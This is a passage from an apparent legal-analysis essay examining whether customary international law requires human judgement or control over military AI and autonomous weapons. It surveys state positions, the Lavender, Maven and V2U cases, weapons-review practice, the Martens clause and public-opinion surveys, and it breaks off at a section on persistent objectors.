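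The directive may soon change, if it has not already. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Secretary of War to update it within 90 days and review it every year. ("Department of War" has been a secondary name for the Department of Defense since September 2025.) The update was due by 3 September 2026 and was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Trump wanted the new version to respect the chain of command and fit a policy of faster AI adoption. He did not mention a duty under international law to keep humans in control, though he criticised America's competitors for using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

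Congress could turn part of the policy into law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force. If enacted, the provision would be state practice. A domestic statute alone would not show acceptance of a customary duty, but it would if Congress or the government explained that international law required the provision.

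The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to use these systems on a large scale. A memo of 30 November 2026 sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to be able to begin operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems. Its creation is not evidence of how autonomous its drones are, since an uncrewed aircraft may still have a pilot on the ground.

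### What the United States says the law requires

American diplomats in Geneva have been more explicit about the law. They hold that IHL already requires human judgment when forces distinguish fighters from civilians, weigh civilian harm and take precautions, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). In March 2025 and March 2026, they also said that IHL does not require the proposed standards of human control. In 2026, they rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

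This is evidence of *opinio juris*, and it divides the second candidate rule in two, because the United States accepts a legal duty of human judgment but denies a duty of human control. In September it joined the consensus on a text that requires "control and human judgment". It may have softened its position, or it may have thought that control built into a machine's design would satisfy the text. Either way, a court could not easily cite the United States in support of a duty to supervise a weapon after launch.

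The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic offers a smaller clue. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Under the department's wording, the law rather than the vendor would set the limits, so the department's view of what the law prohibits became important.

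Sean Parnell, the department's chief spokesman, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. He also said it did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but he did not call those illegal. The department then made an agreement with another company, OpenAI, that barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That clause would apply even if only policy required human control. Statements in a contract dispute deserve less weight than a considered legal position, and these mostly concerned American law. But they are consistent with the directive, in which the human role is the department's choice.

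### Britain, France and NATO

In a policy paper of June 2022, the British government called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It said the level of involvement would depend on the system and its use. Britain has also said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. A later government could change that intention, and Britain did not suggest that other states would break the law by acting differently.

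France has come somewhat closer to making a legal claim. In 2019 its defence minister, Florence Parly, said that France would not entrust decisions of life and death to a machine acting beyond all human control. The ministry's ethics committee later distinguished such machines from partly autonomous weapons, which France may use under conditions, and cited humanitarian law among its reasons. In 2022 France and six other European countries proposed in Geneva that states commit to outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

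France renounces weapons that nobody can direct, which few generals would want because commanders have good military reasons to reject them. The renunciation is therefore weak evidence of how France would limit a drone that an officer launches with a list of permitted targets. For such drones, which are the harder case, France relies on conditions that its own government sets.

NATO's members adopted principles for military AI in 2021. They committed to developing and using it in line with national and international law, and to ensuring clear human responsibility. The principles show broad agreement within the alliance that existing law applies, but they do not specify how much human control is required, and the allies adopted them as part of a strategy.

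### China, Russia, Israel and India

China links human control to the law more directly than the Western powers do. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* reports that Chinese diplomats have repeatedly said weapons must stay "always under human control" to comply with IHL. On its face, this is *opinio juris* for the second candidate rule from one of the states whose view matters most.

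China's proposed ban is much narrower. Its 2022 working paper treats a weapon as unacceptable only if it has all five of these traits: it is lethal, it is fully autonomous with no possibility of intervention, no one can terminate its operation, its effects are indiscriminate, and it evolves in uncontrolled ways. A drone that chose people to kill but could be switched off would remain permissible, provided there was "appropriate" human involvement. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* calls the Chinese position strategically ambiguous. That seems fair, since the legal statement and the narrow ban are compatible only if "control" can mean very little.

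Russia still opposes new rules and would let each state decide the form of human control, while its forces use semi-autonomous systems in Ukraine, according to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026). Israel has published no general policy comparable to the American directive. Its most useful statements are replies to accusations about Gaza and concern software that helps its analysts find targets. India published a framework for trustworthy military AI in October 2024, based on reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. The framework guides developers and evaluators and contains no claim about customary law.

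| State or group | Standard for the human role | How it presents the standard |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Policy; in Geneva, judgment is law but control is not |
| Britain | Context-appropriate involvement | Policy |
| France | No weapon beyond all human control | Policy, with some reliance on IHL |
| NATO | Clear human responsibility | Shared policy |
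| China | "Always under human control" | Partly law, with the content left vague |
| Russia | Control in a form each state chooses | A means of complying with the law |
| Israel | Analysts examine proposed targets | Military directives that refer to international law |
| India | Reliable and transparent systems | Good practice |

Nearly all the states in the table would agree that a person should be held responsible for an attack. But their texts provide much less support for a legal rule, because only the United States and China say fairly directly that IHL requires some human role, and they describe that role differently.

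### Reviewing new weapons

The fourth candidate rule, legal review of new weapons before armed forces field them, has an advantage over the others because it has been in writing since 1977, when states adopted Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, and because a review is a definite act that a state either carries out or does not. If any procedural limit on military AI can become customary law, this is the most likely one.

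More than 170 states, including Russia, China, Britain and France, are parties to Additional Protocol I, so the most useful evidence of custom must come from states outside it, such as the United States, Israel and India. American practice is especially valuable because it began before the protocol existed. The Pentagon ordered legal reviews of weapons in 1974, and Sweden set up a review body the same year. Neither government could have been applying Article 36, which requires such reviews, because states did not adopt the protocol until 1977.

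Few examples are known. When the ICRC published a guide to weapons reviews in 2006, only six states had given it the documents establishing their procedures: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. Others have since described their systems in Geneva, but most of the protocol's parties still have no visible practice, even though the treaty binds them.

Jevglevskaja (2021), in *Weapons Review Obligation under Customary International Law*, asked whether states review new weapons at the earliest stage of acquisition because they believe the law requires it. She applied the North Sea standard of "extensive and virtually uniform" practice and found that states do not meet it. She also found too little practice and *opinio juris* to support a narrower duty, under which a state could wait to review a weapon until just before fielding it.

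Other lawyers disagree. In its 2006 guide, the ICRC wrote that the duty to review new weapons arguably binds every state, because a state that may not use illegal weapons must find out whether a new weapon is illegal. This argument also makes practical sense, since an army that buys a target-recognition system without checking whether it can tell a soldier from a farmer may find out only after an attack.

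But a duty to avoid illegal weapons doesn't necessarily include a duty to review weapons in a particular way. A small army could buy a rifle that a dozen others already use, or rely on its legal advisers in the field. Its checks might be poor, but it would break the law only when it used an unlawful weapon or failed to take a required precaution. The second Tallinn Manual makes a similar distinction. It treats ensuring that cyber weapons comply with the law as a duty of every state, but formal review as a duty only of parties to the protocol.

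Two of the organisations most sympathetic to the rule have also been cautious about its status. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law lists 161 rules, none of which is a duty to review weapons. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch called reviews a legal obligation "for many states", citing Article 36, but did not say that they bind all states.

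American practice comes closest to filling the gap. Under the directive, the deputy secretary of defence may waive approval by the senior officials when the military need is urgent, but may not waive the legal review. That suggests the department regards the review as more than a convenience. However, its law-of-war manual discusses the reviews under the heading of department policy. Until the United States says that custom requires the reviews, an outsider cannot tell whether it conducts them out of a sense of international duty or because of a domestic regulation.

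The evidence now public better supports Jevglevskaja's conclusion. That conclusion also weakens the case for stricter versions of the rule, such as one requiring a new review each time machine learning changes how a weapon selects targets. If half a century of ordinary reviews has not produced a customary duty, a few years of reviewing systems that learn are unlikely to have produced a stricter one.

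### Software that recommends and weapons that select

Much reporting about "AI targeting" concerns decision-support systems. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) distinguishes these from autonomous weapons because they do not apply force themselves. An army that uses software to list targets therefore provides evidence about how humans must check targets, but almost none about the third candidate rule, which would ban autonomous weapons from targeting people.

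The customary rule on precautions already requires attackers to verify their targets. An officer firing a conventional missile knows the target and can verify it before launch, but an officer who tells an autonomous weapon to search an area for enemy tanks knows only the category of target.

The ICRC holds that the human must complete the legal assessment before activating the weapon. Sari argues that this is impossible because the duty applies to the actual vehicle or person attacked, which the weapon has not yet found. In his account, the officer defines the category of target and judges whether the sensors are reliable enough for the area, while the machine gathers information about the individual object and matches it to the category.

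On Sari's argument, an army does not meet its duty of verification just because an officer has approved a category of targets and pressed a button. Supporters of a strict human-control rule cannot rely on that duty alone either, since part of it may have to be carried out when no human is watching.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes defining autonomous weapons by function and including software. Under its definition, a program that fuses sensor data, picks a target and assigns a drone to strike it is an autonomous weapon if no operator intervenes, even though the program carries no explosive. The proposal makes sense for that case. It doesn't cover every recommendation tool, because a program that waits for an officer's approval has not itself engaged a target. Whether that approval is a real decision is a separate question, and the wars in Gaza and Iran have made it urgent.

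### Ukraine

Navies have long defended ships against missiles with autonomous guns such as the American Phalanx, which more than twenty other states have adopted. The war in Ukraine is the main test of whether armies also use such autonomy against ground targets.

CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Most of these drones still depend heavily on people. A typical strike needs three to six people, including a pilot for each drone and a commander who decides whether to attack. Software that recognises targets or helps a drone navigate is already routine. Often, a pilot chooses a vehicle and the drone keeps following it after jamming cuts the radio link. Such a drone is semi-autonomous because a human chose the target.

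The strongest allegation of full autonomy concerns the V2U, a Russian attack drone. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published an analysis of its components and said the drone could search for and select targets by itself. CSIS states that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia "has come closest" with the V2U, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The drone and its onboard computer are well documented, but it is much less certain how often the drone has chosen a target in combat without a human, and whether any of those targets were people.

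The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, published in June 2026, describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality". That is true under its broad definition, which includes missile-defence guns, but it does not establish what the V2U does.

### Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published an account of a program called Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew the program was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The officers interviewed also said the army had permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant.

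The Lieber Institute repeats several of these figures to argue that human oversight can become a formality when software produces targets faster than people can check them. The figures come from the same anonymous interviews, so repeating them does not corroborate them. But the sources described work they had taken part in, and Israel confirmed that it used software in this field.

Israel's army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the program as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The army said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and in the army's own additional restrictions. It also denied carrying out strikes when it expected excessive civilian harm.

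The dispute is therefore about a decision-support system, and mostly about whether officers followed their orders. Neither side described a weapon that selected and killed people without human approval.

### The Iran war of 2026

The United States began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Five days later, Bloomberg reported that American forces were relying on AI as a key tool to speed up their operations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) cites the article in its case for a treaty. The forces' main AI system was Maven, which CSIS describes as intelligence and targeting software. The use of AI in planning is well established, and the military acknowledged it.

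A missile strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war led to accusations that the software had contributed to the error. Iranian officials said more than 150 people died, many of them children. American press reports on a preliminary military inquiry pointed to outdated intelligence about the site. Outdated intelligence can mislead a human planner as easily as a program, so the claim that AI contributed remains unproven.

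Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of American forces in the region, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Several witnesses at a congressional hearing in September doubted that this was enough, saying that human approval might not ensure control when AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their testimony is useful evidence about how the systems work, but it is not the legal view of the United States.

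### When a breach supports a rule

A rule can survive many breaches if the accused states deny the facts or plead an exception, as in the *Nicaragua* and chemical weapons cases. Governments that torture prisoners nearly always deny it, and lawyers do not conclude that torture is lawful because it has many victims. The denial shows that the government would not defend the conduct openly.

Breaches weaken a rule when states admit them, claim a right to act as they did and meet little protest. Breaches can also weaken a rule when all sides commit them. At Nuremberg in 1946, the tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the rules on submarine warfare. It did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had confirmed that his own submarines also waged unrestricted war in the Pacific from the first day.

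A denial counts only if the accused government is responding to a rule. A government may deny a story because it is embarrassing or untrue, without thinking that the alleged conduct would have been illegal. It also matters who makes the accusation. Most accusations about AI in Gaza came from journalists, campaigners and UN officials, including Secretary-General António Guterres, who said that algorithms should not make life-and-death decisions. Their statements are not state practice, although a government's reply to them can be.

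| Case | What the accused state said | What the answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender in Gaza | Analysts must verify each target under army directives and international law | IHL applies; some support for a human check as part of legal verification |
| Maven in Iran | Humans make the final decisions | A human role as fact or policy, with no statement about law |
| The V2U in Ukraine | Russia's general position is that existing law is sufficient | IHL applies; nothing clear on weapons that select people |

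Israel's reply is the most valuable of the three. It said that humans had to make an independent check. If it thought the law let an officer simply adopt a machine's choice, saying so would have been convenient. But it based this requirement on its own directives and used international law to define who may be a target. A cautious reading is that Israel accepts a duty to verify targets, which was already customary, and that its military orders require humans to perform it.

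Cooper's assurance is weaker because, like the American promises about nuclear launches, it did not mention a legal duty. A later administration could abandon the practice without contradicting him.

If the allegation were proved, Russia's use of the V2U drone would be the most important case, because it concerns a weapon that selects its own targets. If Russia admitted the use and claimed it was legal, that would count directly against a ban on using such weapons against people. If Russia instead insisted that a human had chosen every target, that would modestly support the ban, though Russia might only be correcting the facts. A general statement that existing law is enough would not count for or against the ban. Other states' silence proves little while they are unsure what the drone did.

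So far, no major power has answered an accusation by arguing that a machine may lawfully choose people to kill without human judgement. This supports the modest version of the second candidate rule. The support would be stronger if the accusers were governments and named the rule they thought the other side had broken.

### The American reply to the Red Cross study

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether official denials and manuals deserve this much attention. The ICRC relied heavily on such material in its 2005 study of customary humanitarian law. In November 2006 John Bellinger and William Haynes, the legal advisers of the US State and Defense Departments, sent the organisation a long reply. They thought the study's method made it too easy to conclude that a rule was customary, though they did not reject every rule in it.

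On state practice, they objected mainly that the study gave too much weight to written material, such as military manuals and official guidelines, and too little to what states do in military operations. They also objected to its use of statements by the ICRC and non-governmental organisations, and to its treatment of states with the most experience of war. On *opinio juris*, they argued that a manual may include an instruction for policy reasons, so the instruction cannot prove that a state feels legally bound. They tested these criticisms on four rules, including one on environmental damage and one on exploding bullets.

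Jean-Marie Henckaerts, one of the study's two editors, replied for the ICRC in 2007 that the study had taken account of operations, including the reactions of other states, and that manuals and official statements also count as practice. Counting battlefield conduct alone would give absurd results. Armies have attacked civilians in many wars, but the attackers' denials and other states' condemnations show that the rule against such attacks still holds.

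In the *Tadić* case, the ICTY observed that armies usually keep independent observers away from the fighting and withhold information or mislead the public about it. It concluded that a court therefore has to rely mainly on official statements, military manuals and judicial decisions.

The International Law Commission later accepted part of each side's argument. A manual counts as practice, but one that states only a policy does not show acceptance as law. The American criticism is therefore strongest on *opinio juris*, and it applies to Directive 3000.09 as much as to any foreign text. Supporters of a human-control rule cannot use the directive as proof of a legal duty while the Department of Defense calls it policy.

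For some candidate rules, the result would depend on whether the evidence came from written policies or from operations. Written policies favour human control, because almost every government endorses it in some form. In operations, human control varies: missile-defence guns fire by themselves, drones follow a target chosen by a pilot, and analysts may have approved targets in seconds. These operations strongly support the legality of autonomous defence against missiles, but they make it difficult to claim a general practice of close supervision.

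### How much secrecy hides

The United States demands more evidence from operations, but the states that could supply it keep it secret. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Pentagon officials stressed that the department intended to act in a trustworthy way, but repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the directive's review or whether they had approved any autonomous weapon. The United States is more open than most states, so if its practice is this hard to count, a reliable count for Russia, China or Israel is not possible.

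Secrecy obscures the evidence for some candidate rules more than others. It has little effect on the rule that IHL applies, since governments affirm this in public. For human judgement and control, outsiders can read the policies but cannot see how long an operator took to decide, what the screen displayed or how often operators rejected the software's suggestions. Even less evidence is available on weapons that target people, because the same drone may have one mode in which a pilot chooses the target and another in which software selects it.

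Because weapons reviews can be secret, Jevglevskaja's finding covers only the practice that states have disclosed. Dozens of governments may review weapons without saying so. Undisclosed reviews cannot help to prove a customary rule, but the position could change quickly if governments disclosed them. A defence ministry could publish the number of reviews it does each year and the legal duty it believes it is fulfilling, without naming the weapons. If the United States, Israel and India did so and cited custom as the source of that duty, they would supply the evidence from states outside the protocol that the rule now lacks.

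## Public conscience: the Martens clause and opinion surveys

Most proposed rules lack the visible state practice that custom requires, and secrecy may keep some state practice hidden for years. Some lawyers and campaigners argue that moral revulsion at machines that kill can make up for the missing practice. They cite the Martens clause, a provision in several treaties on war that invokes humanity and public conscience, and surveys in which most respondents oppose autonomous weapons.

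### A compromise of 1899

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments could not agree on the status of civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. Large military powers wanted to be free to execute them, while smaller states wanted them to count as lawful combatants (Ticehurst, *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict*, 1997). Fyodor Martens, a lawyer in the Russian delegation, broke the deadlock with a declaration that went into the preamble of the convention on land warfare. Under this declaration, until states wrote a fuller code, people in war would remain protected by principles that result from the usages of civilised nations, "the laws of humanity, and the requirements of the public conscience".

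Martens probably did not intend his clause to have wider implications. Hayashi (2008), in *The Martens Clause and Military Necessity*, finds no sign that he saw any, and notes that historians often portray him as a practical diplomat serving an imperial power.

States have since repeated the clause in the 1949 Geneva Conventions, the preamble of the CCW and Additional Protocol I. Under the protocol, adopted in 1977, people whom no treaty covers remain protected by principles based on custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". Its drafters also moved the clause from the preamble to the first article.

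### Reminder, guide or source of law

Britain gave the clause its narrowest reading in the nuclear case. It accepted that a weapon is not lawful merely because no treaty bans it, but said that anyone who calls the weapon unlawful must show that custom bans it. On this reading, the clause only confirms that custom still applies. Russia went further and argued that the treaties of 1949 and 1977 had made the clause redundant, although those treaties repeat it. In 2015, however, Russia told a CCW meeting that the clause was an integral part of customary law. The narrow reading also makes two of the three sources the clause lists, humanity and public conscience, redundant. If they count only once they have become custom, the drafters had no reason to list them separately.

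The ICTY used the clause as a guide to interpretation in *Kupreškić*, a case about a 1993 massacre in the Bosnian village of Ahmići. Its judges held that courts must refer to humanity and public conscience whenever a rule of IHL is too loose or imprecise, though neither is an independent source of law (ICTY (2000)). The rules on precautions, for example, leave attackers much discretion, which the judges wanted courts to construe as narrowly as possible. They also reasoned that a series of attacks that each harmed some civilians and fell in a legal grey area might be unlawful when taken together, because the pattern put too many civilians at risk. The same reasoning could apply to an army whose targeting software produces hundreds of borderline strikes.

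Judge Shahabuddeen favoured the widest reading, in which humanity and public conscience can make conduct unlawful by themselves. He argued in 1996 that the Court had called the clause a rule, and that a clause which only pointed to other rules would not be one. He also cited the Belgian delegate of 1899, who dropped his objections to parts of the convention once the conference had adopted Martens's declaration, presumably because he thought it gave real protection.

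The English lawyer Christopher Greenwood had objected in 1995 that public conscience is too vague to support a separate rule. Shahabuddeen's approach partly meets this objection, because he accepted only authoritative evidence of public conscience, such as General Assembly resolutions. But those resolutions depend on the votes of governments, and some states vote against them. Ticehurst argues that without the wide reading, powerful states can keep any weapon legal by refusing both treaties and custom. This is a fair complaint about how international law works, but it does not show that states have agreed to change the law.

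No international court has clearly adopted the widest reading. Hayashi points out that the International Court of Justice came close in 1986 and 1996, when it identified basic principles of humanitarian law by appealing to humanity rather than examining state practice. But hardly any government disputed those principles, such as the protection of civilians, so the two cases offer less support for a limit on autonomous weapons that the United States and Russia oppose.

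Paulina Rob concludes in *Study 2.0 Featuring the Martens Clause* (Articles of War) that on every reading the clause is a tool for finding or interpreting law rather than a rule of conduct. The ICRC left the clause out of its 2005 study of customary law because the clause's content was not developed in enough detail.

### Can strong conviction replace practice?

Antonio Cassese, the Italian lawyer who presided over the *Kupreškić* trial, also used the clause to argue that in humanitarian law strong *opinio juris* could make up for scant or inconsistent practice. The idea has some appeal, because conduct in battle is a poor guide to what governments think the law is. According to *When state practice does not exist* (2021), international tribunals have often turned to humanity and public conscience, as in *Kupreškić*, when they could not find enough practice.

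The judgment applied the idea to reprisals, unlawful acts that a state commits to make its enemy obey the law. Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilians in combat zones, but the United States, India, Israel and several other states had not ratified it. The judges admitted that no consistent practice supported a customary ban. They relied instead on American and Dutch military manuals, a 1970 General Assembly resolution, the large number of states that had joined the protocol, and the fact that in fifty years of wars apparently only Iraq had claimed a right to such reprisals. They concluded that a customary ban had formed under the pressure of humanity and public conscience, and that it bound even the states that had wanted to keep the right to use such reprisals.

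The evidence against the ban was substantial, and the judges mentioned much of it themselves. A British manual of 1958 allowed such reprisals, France had called the protocol's ban contrary to existing law, and Britain had made a reservation on the subject in 1998. Britain's next manual expressly rejected the tribunal's finding. According to Cryer's *International Criminal Tribunals and the Sources of International Law* (2012), the ICTY's own appeal judges probably accepted in *Martić* in 2008 that reprisals against civilians could be lawful under strict conditions.

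Cryer also criticises Cassese for blurring, in *Kupreškić*, his own earlier distinction between *opinio juris*, the belief that something is already law, and *opinio necessitatis*, the belief that the law ought to change. Cassese treated a perceived social need as if it were legal conviction. Campaigners would make the same mistake if they treated support for a treaty on autonomous weapons as a belief that custom already forbids such weapons.

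Cassese had more success with *Tadić*, in which the ICTY extended many of the laws of war to civil wars. That decision was also controversial in 1995, but three years later diplomats were citing it in the negotiations on the International Criminal Court. According to Cryer, governments found it awkward to object because *Tadić* held them to positions they had already taken in public. A court could likewise hold the United States and China to their statements in Geneva and recognise a duty of human judgement. It could not recognise a ban on targeting people in this way, because too few governments have said that one exists.

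### The case that these weapons fail the test

A 2018 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic makes the fullest argument from the Martens clause. It concerns fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that select and attack targets without meaningful human control.

The first half of the argument is about humanity. Treating people humanely takes compassion, which a machine cannot feel, and judgement, which the report predicted that programmers could not reproduce for every situation in war. Most people also resist killing, and this resistance can save lives that the law would allow a soldier to take. The report also argues that a machine violates human dignity even when it hits the right target, because it cannot understand what a human life is worth.

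These points differ in strength. The doubt about machines' judgement is a prediction from 2018 that better systems could prove wrong. Human compassion is an uncertain safeguard, since soldiers also kill out of fear, anger and revenge. The argument from dignity does not depend on how well the machine performs, but its proponents have to explain why a mine or an artillery shell, which also understands nothing, does not violate dignity in the same way.

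As evidence of public conscience, Human Rights Watch cited surveys, open letters from thousands of AI researchers and more than 160 religious leaders, and the positions of governments. By April 2018, 26 states supported a ban. The African Group at the UN called it "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant, and against public conscience" to let machines decide who lives or dies. Because that statement came from governments, it is better evidence of their view of the law than an open letter.

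The Human Rights Watch report's main precedent is the ban on blinding lasers. In the early 1990s the ICRC and others called these weapons socially unacceptable, and in 1995 the CCW's parties banned them before any army had used them widely. The European Parliament, echoing the clause, said that deliberate blinding contravened custom, humanity and public conscience. But the states that shared this revulsion still used a protocol to ban the lasers, and they used treaties to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The United States told a CCW meeting in 2015 that the clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon", though it called humanity and public conscience relevant to the moral debate. The clause has never outlawed a weapon by itself, which supports the American position. Human Rights Watch also ended its report by asking for a treaty.

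### The freedom not to kill

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, set aside the dispute over performance and assume that autonomous weapons might follow the law better than soldiers do. They still object because humanitarian law permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. A soldier who comes upon an enemy bathing in a river may shoot or decide not to. An autonomous weapon that attacks every lawful target it finds removes that choice, and with it the target's hope of mercy. War would then tend towards all the violence the law allows.

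This also answers the comparison with the artillery shell, at least in part. Nobody can spare the target once a shell is in flight, but a person usually decided to fire it at that particular target. With an autonomous weapon, the last human decision may concern only an area and a category of people. An officer could still show restraint by not launching the weapon, but could not choose to spare a particular person it finds.

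Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a large enough reduction in civilian deaths could outweigh their objection, and that engineers might one day build machines that hold back. They find it difficult to say that existing law prohibits autonomous weapons, but suggest that a court could use the Martens clause to fill the gap with a duty of meaningful human control.

Shany and Shereshevsky see two risks in deriving new duties from the principle of humanity. The first is that important states may ignore the result. In 2009 the ICRC published guidance that derived a duty to use the least harmful means against fighters from humanity and military necessity, and major states and commentators largely rejected it. The second is that military lawyers could argue that if humanity can create duties that no treaty contains, necessity might create permissions, for example to refuse relief convoys. Shany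 and Shereshevsky therefore prefer new rules. They think human rights law offers better support in the meantime, because the UN Human Rights Committee has linked the right to life to dignity and has questioned whether autonomous weapons are compatible with that right. They acknowledge that the committee left the question open and that states may not accept the argument.

### What people tell pollsters

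Human Rights Watch's report collected the first four surveys in the table. Stop Killer Robots commissioned the last two.

| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charli Carpenter, 2013 | 1,000 Americans | The trend towards using fully autonomous weapons | 55% opposed |
| Open Roboethics Initiative, 2015 | Over 1,000 people from 54 countries | Developing and using lethal autonomous weapons | 56% opposed |
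| Ipsos, 2017 | 11,500 people in 25 countries | Using autonomous weapons | 56% opposed |
| Belgian poll, 2018 | About 1,000 Belgians | Whether Belgium should support efforts to ban them | 60% in favour, 23% against |
| Ipsos, 2018 | About 19,000 people in 26 countries | Using lethal autonomous weapons in war | 61% opposed |
| Ipsos, 2020 | About 19,000 people in 28 countries | The same | 61% opposed |

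Opposition is consistently broad across the surveys, but not overwhelming. Some of the detailed findings rest on small or unrepresentative samples. The 2015 survey averaged about twenty respondents per country. Carpenter reported that 73 percent of active-duty soldiers were opposed, but they make up less than one percent of American adults, so an ordinary sample of 1,000 would contain only a handful. In India, little more than a third of respondents opposed the weapons in the later Ipsos polls, and online panels there overrepresent educated city dwellers.

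Survey answers also change with the circumstances described. The American political scientist Michael Horowitz ran two survey experiments for *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them when doing so would protect American troops. A majority that opposes the weapons when asked without context may therefore not support a ban that applies regardless of what the enemy does. The shift in answers doesn't prove that the original opposition was insincere, since saving soldiers' lives is also a moral reason.

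*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the most detailed international evidence. For the study, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026 in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents judged six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. In each group, the software either advised a human, acted with a human in the loop, or acted alone.

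Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries. Jungherr and colleagues describe the public as otherwise "conditionally permissive". Belief that AI is beneficial best predicted support for military AI in general, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. A principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for views on fully autonomous lethal force. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought their country could not do without it.

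The study therefore supports a distinction in the candidate rules. People are uneasy about weapons that kill without a human decision, but show little sign of general revulsion against the decision-support systems that armies already use.

### Why a poll is not *opinio juris*

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, a critic of autonomous weapons, set out the limits of polling in an ICRC (2017) blog post. No one has a reliable way to sample the whole world, wording affects the answers, few respondents know much about the weapons, and opinions can shift quickly. He distinguishes "the conscience of the public", a mere sum of opinions, from "the public conscience", which he defines as the outcome of open and inclusive debate in which people must give reasons. Human Rights Watch also accepts that polls alone are not enough.

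Sparrow's account makes public conscience a more serious idea but also makes it harder to measure. Someone would have to decide when the debate had concluded, and states disagree about that as much as they do about the weapons.

Even a perfect poll would not be evidence of custom, because custom depends on what states accept as law, and respondents do not speak for states. The surveys also measure whether people approve of a weapon, not whether they think the law already forbids it. Governments can differ widely from their citizens. About 55 percent of Americans opposed the weapons in the 2020 poll, but five years later their government voted against the General Assembly's resolution. Public opinion can still influence the law indirectly if it persuades a government to declare that international law requires human control.

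The clause is most useful for the second candidate rule, human judgement and control. Lawyers disagree about whether the existing rules on precautions require a person to judge each attack, and under the *Kupreškić* approach a court should resolve such doubts in favour of protecting civilians. That would usually support a human check. But if a government could show that its system makes fewer mistakes than its soldiers, protecting civilians might mean leaving the decision to the machine. Supporters of a human check would then have to argue from dignity and the freedom to show mercy, on which states agree much less. In September 2026 the GGE deleted the paragraph on ethical considerations from its text.

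The clause offers a moral case for a treaty banning weapons that target people, as it did for blinding lasers, and the surveys suggest that such a treaty would be popular. But the clause cannot replace acceptance by states, which the ban still lacks. It also cannot create a duty to review new weapons, although officials who review them can consider humanity and public conscience where the law is unclear. A nuclear power could cite the clause as a legal reason for keeping humans in charge of launch decisions, which would be better evidence of custom than another policy statement. The clause adds little to the rule that IHL applies to military AI, since governments already accept that rule.

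## Which states could escape the rule or stop it from forming

Public opinion affects custom only through governments, and some governments oppose limits on military AI. If enough states oppose a rule, or if the states whose practice matters most oppose it, the rule never forms. If it forms despite some opposition, a state that opposed it openly and continuously while it was forming may still escape it as a "persistent objector".

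A state can try to stop a rule from forming while also seeking an exemption in case it does. For much of the twentieth century, Britain, the United States and Japan recognised a territorial sea of only three miles, while other states claimed twelve or more. The UN's International Law Commission cites this kind of opposition to a wider limit as an example in the commentary to its 2018 conclusions. Such states may have hoped to keep a narrow limit as the general rule, but in any event they did not want others to enforce a wider one against them. Twelve miles became the general rule, and all three countries had adopted it by the end of 1988.

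A state that denies a rule exists can leave its opponent to prove the rule, but once a court finds that the rule exists, a state that claims an exemption must prove its own record of objection. The Commission says that a "significant number" of opposing states can stop a rule from forming, but it doesn't specify how many. In the nuclear case, a minority was enough because it included the nuclear-armed states and allies that relied on their weapons.

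### What an objector has to do

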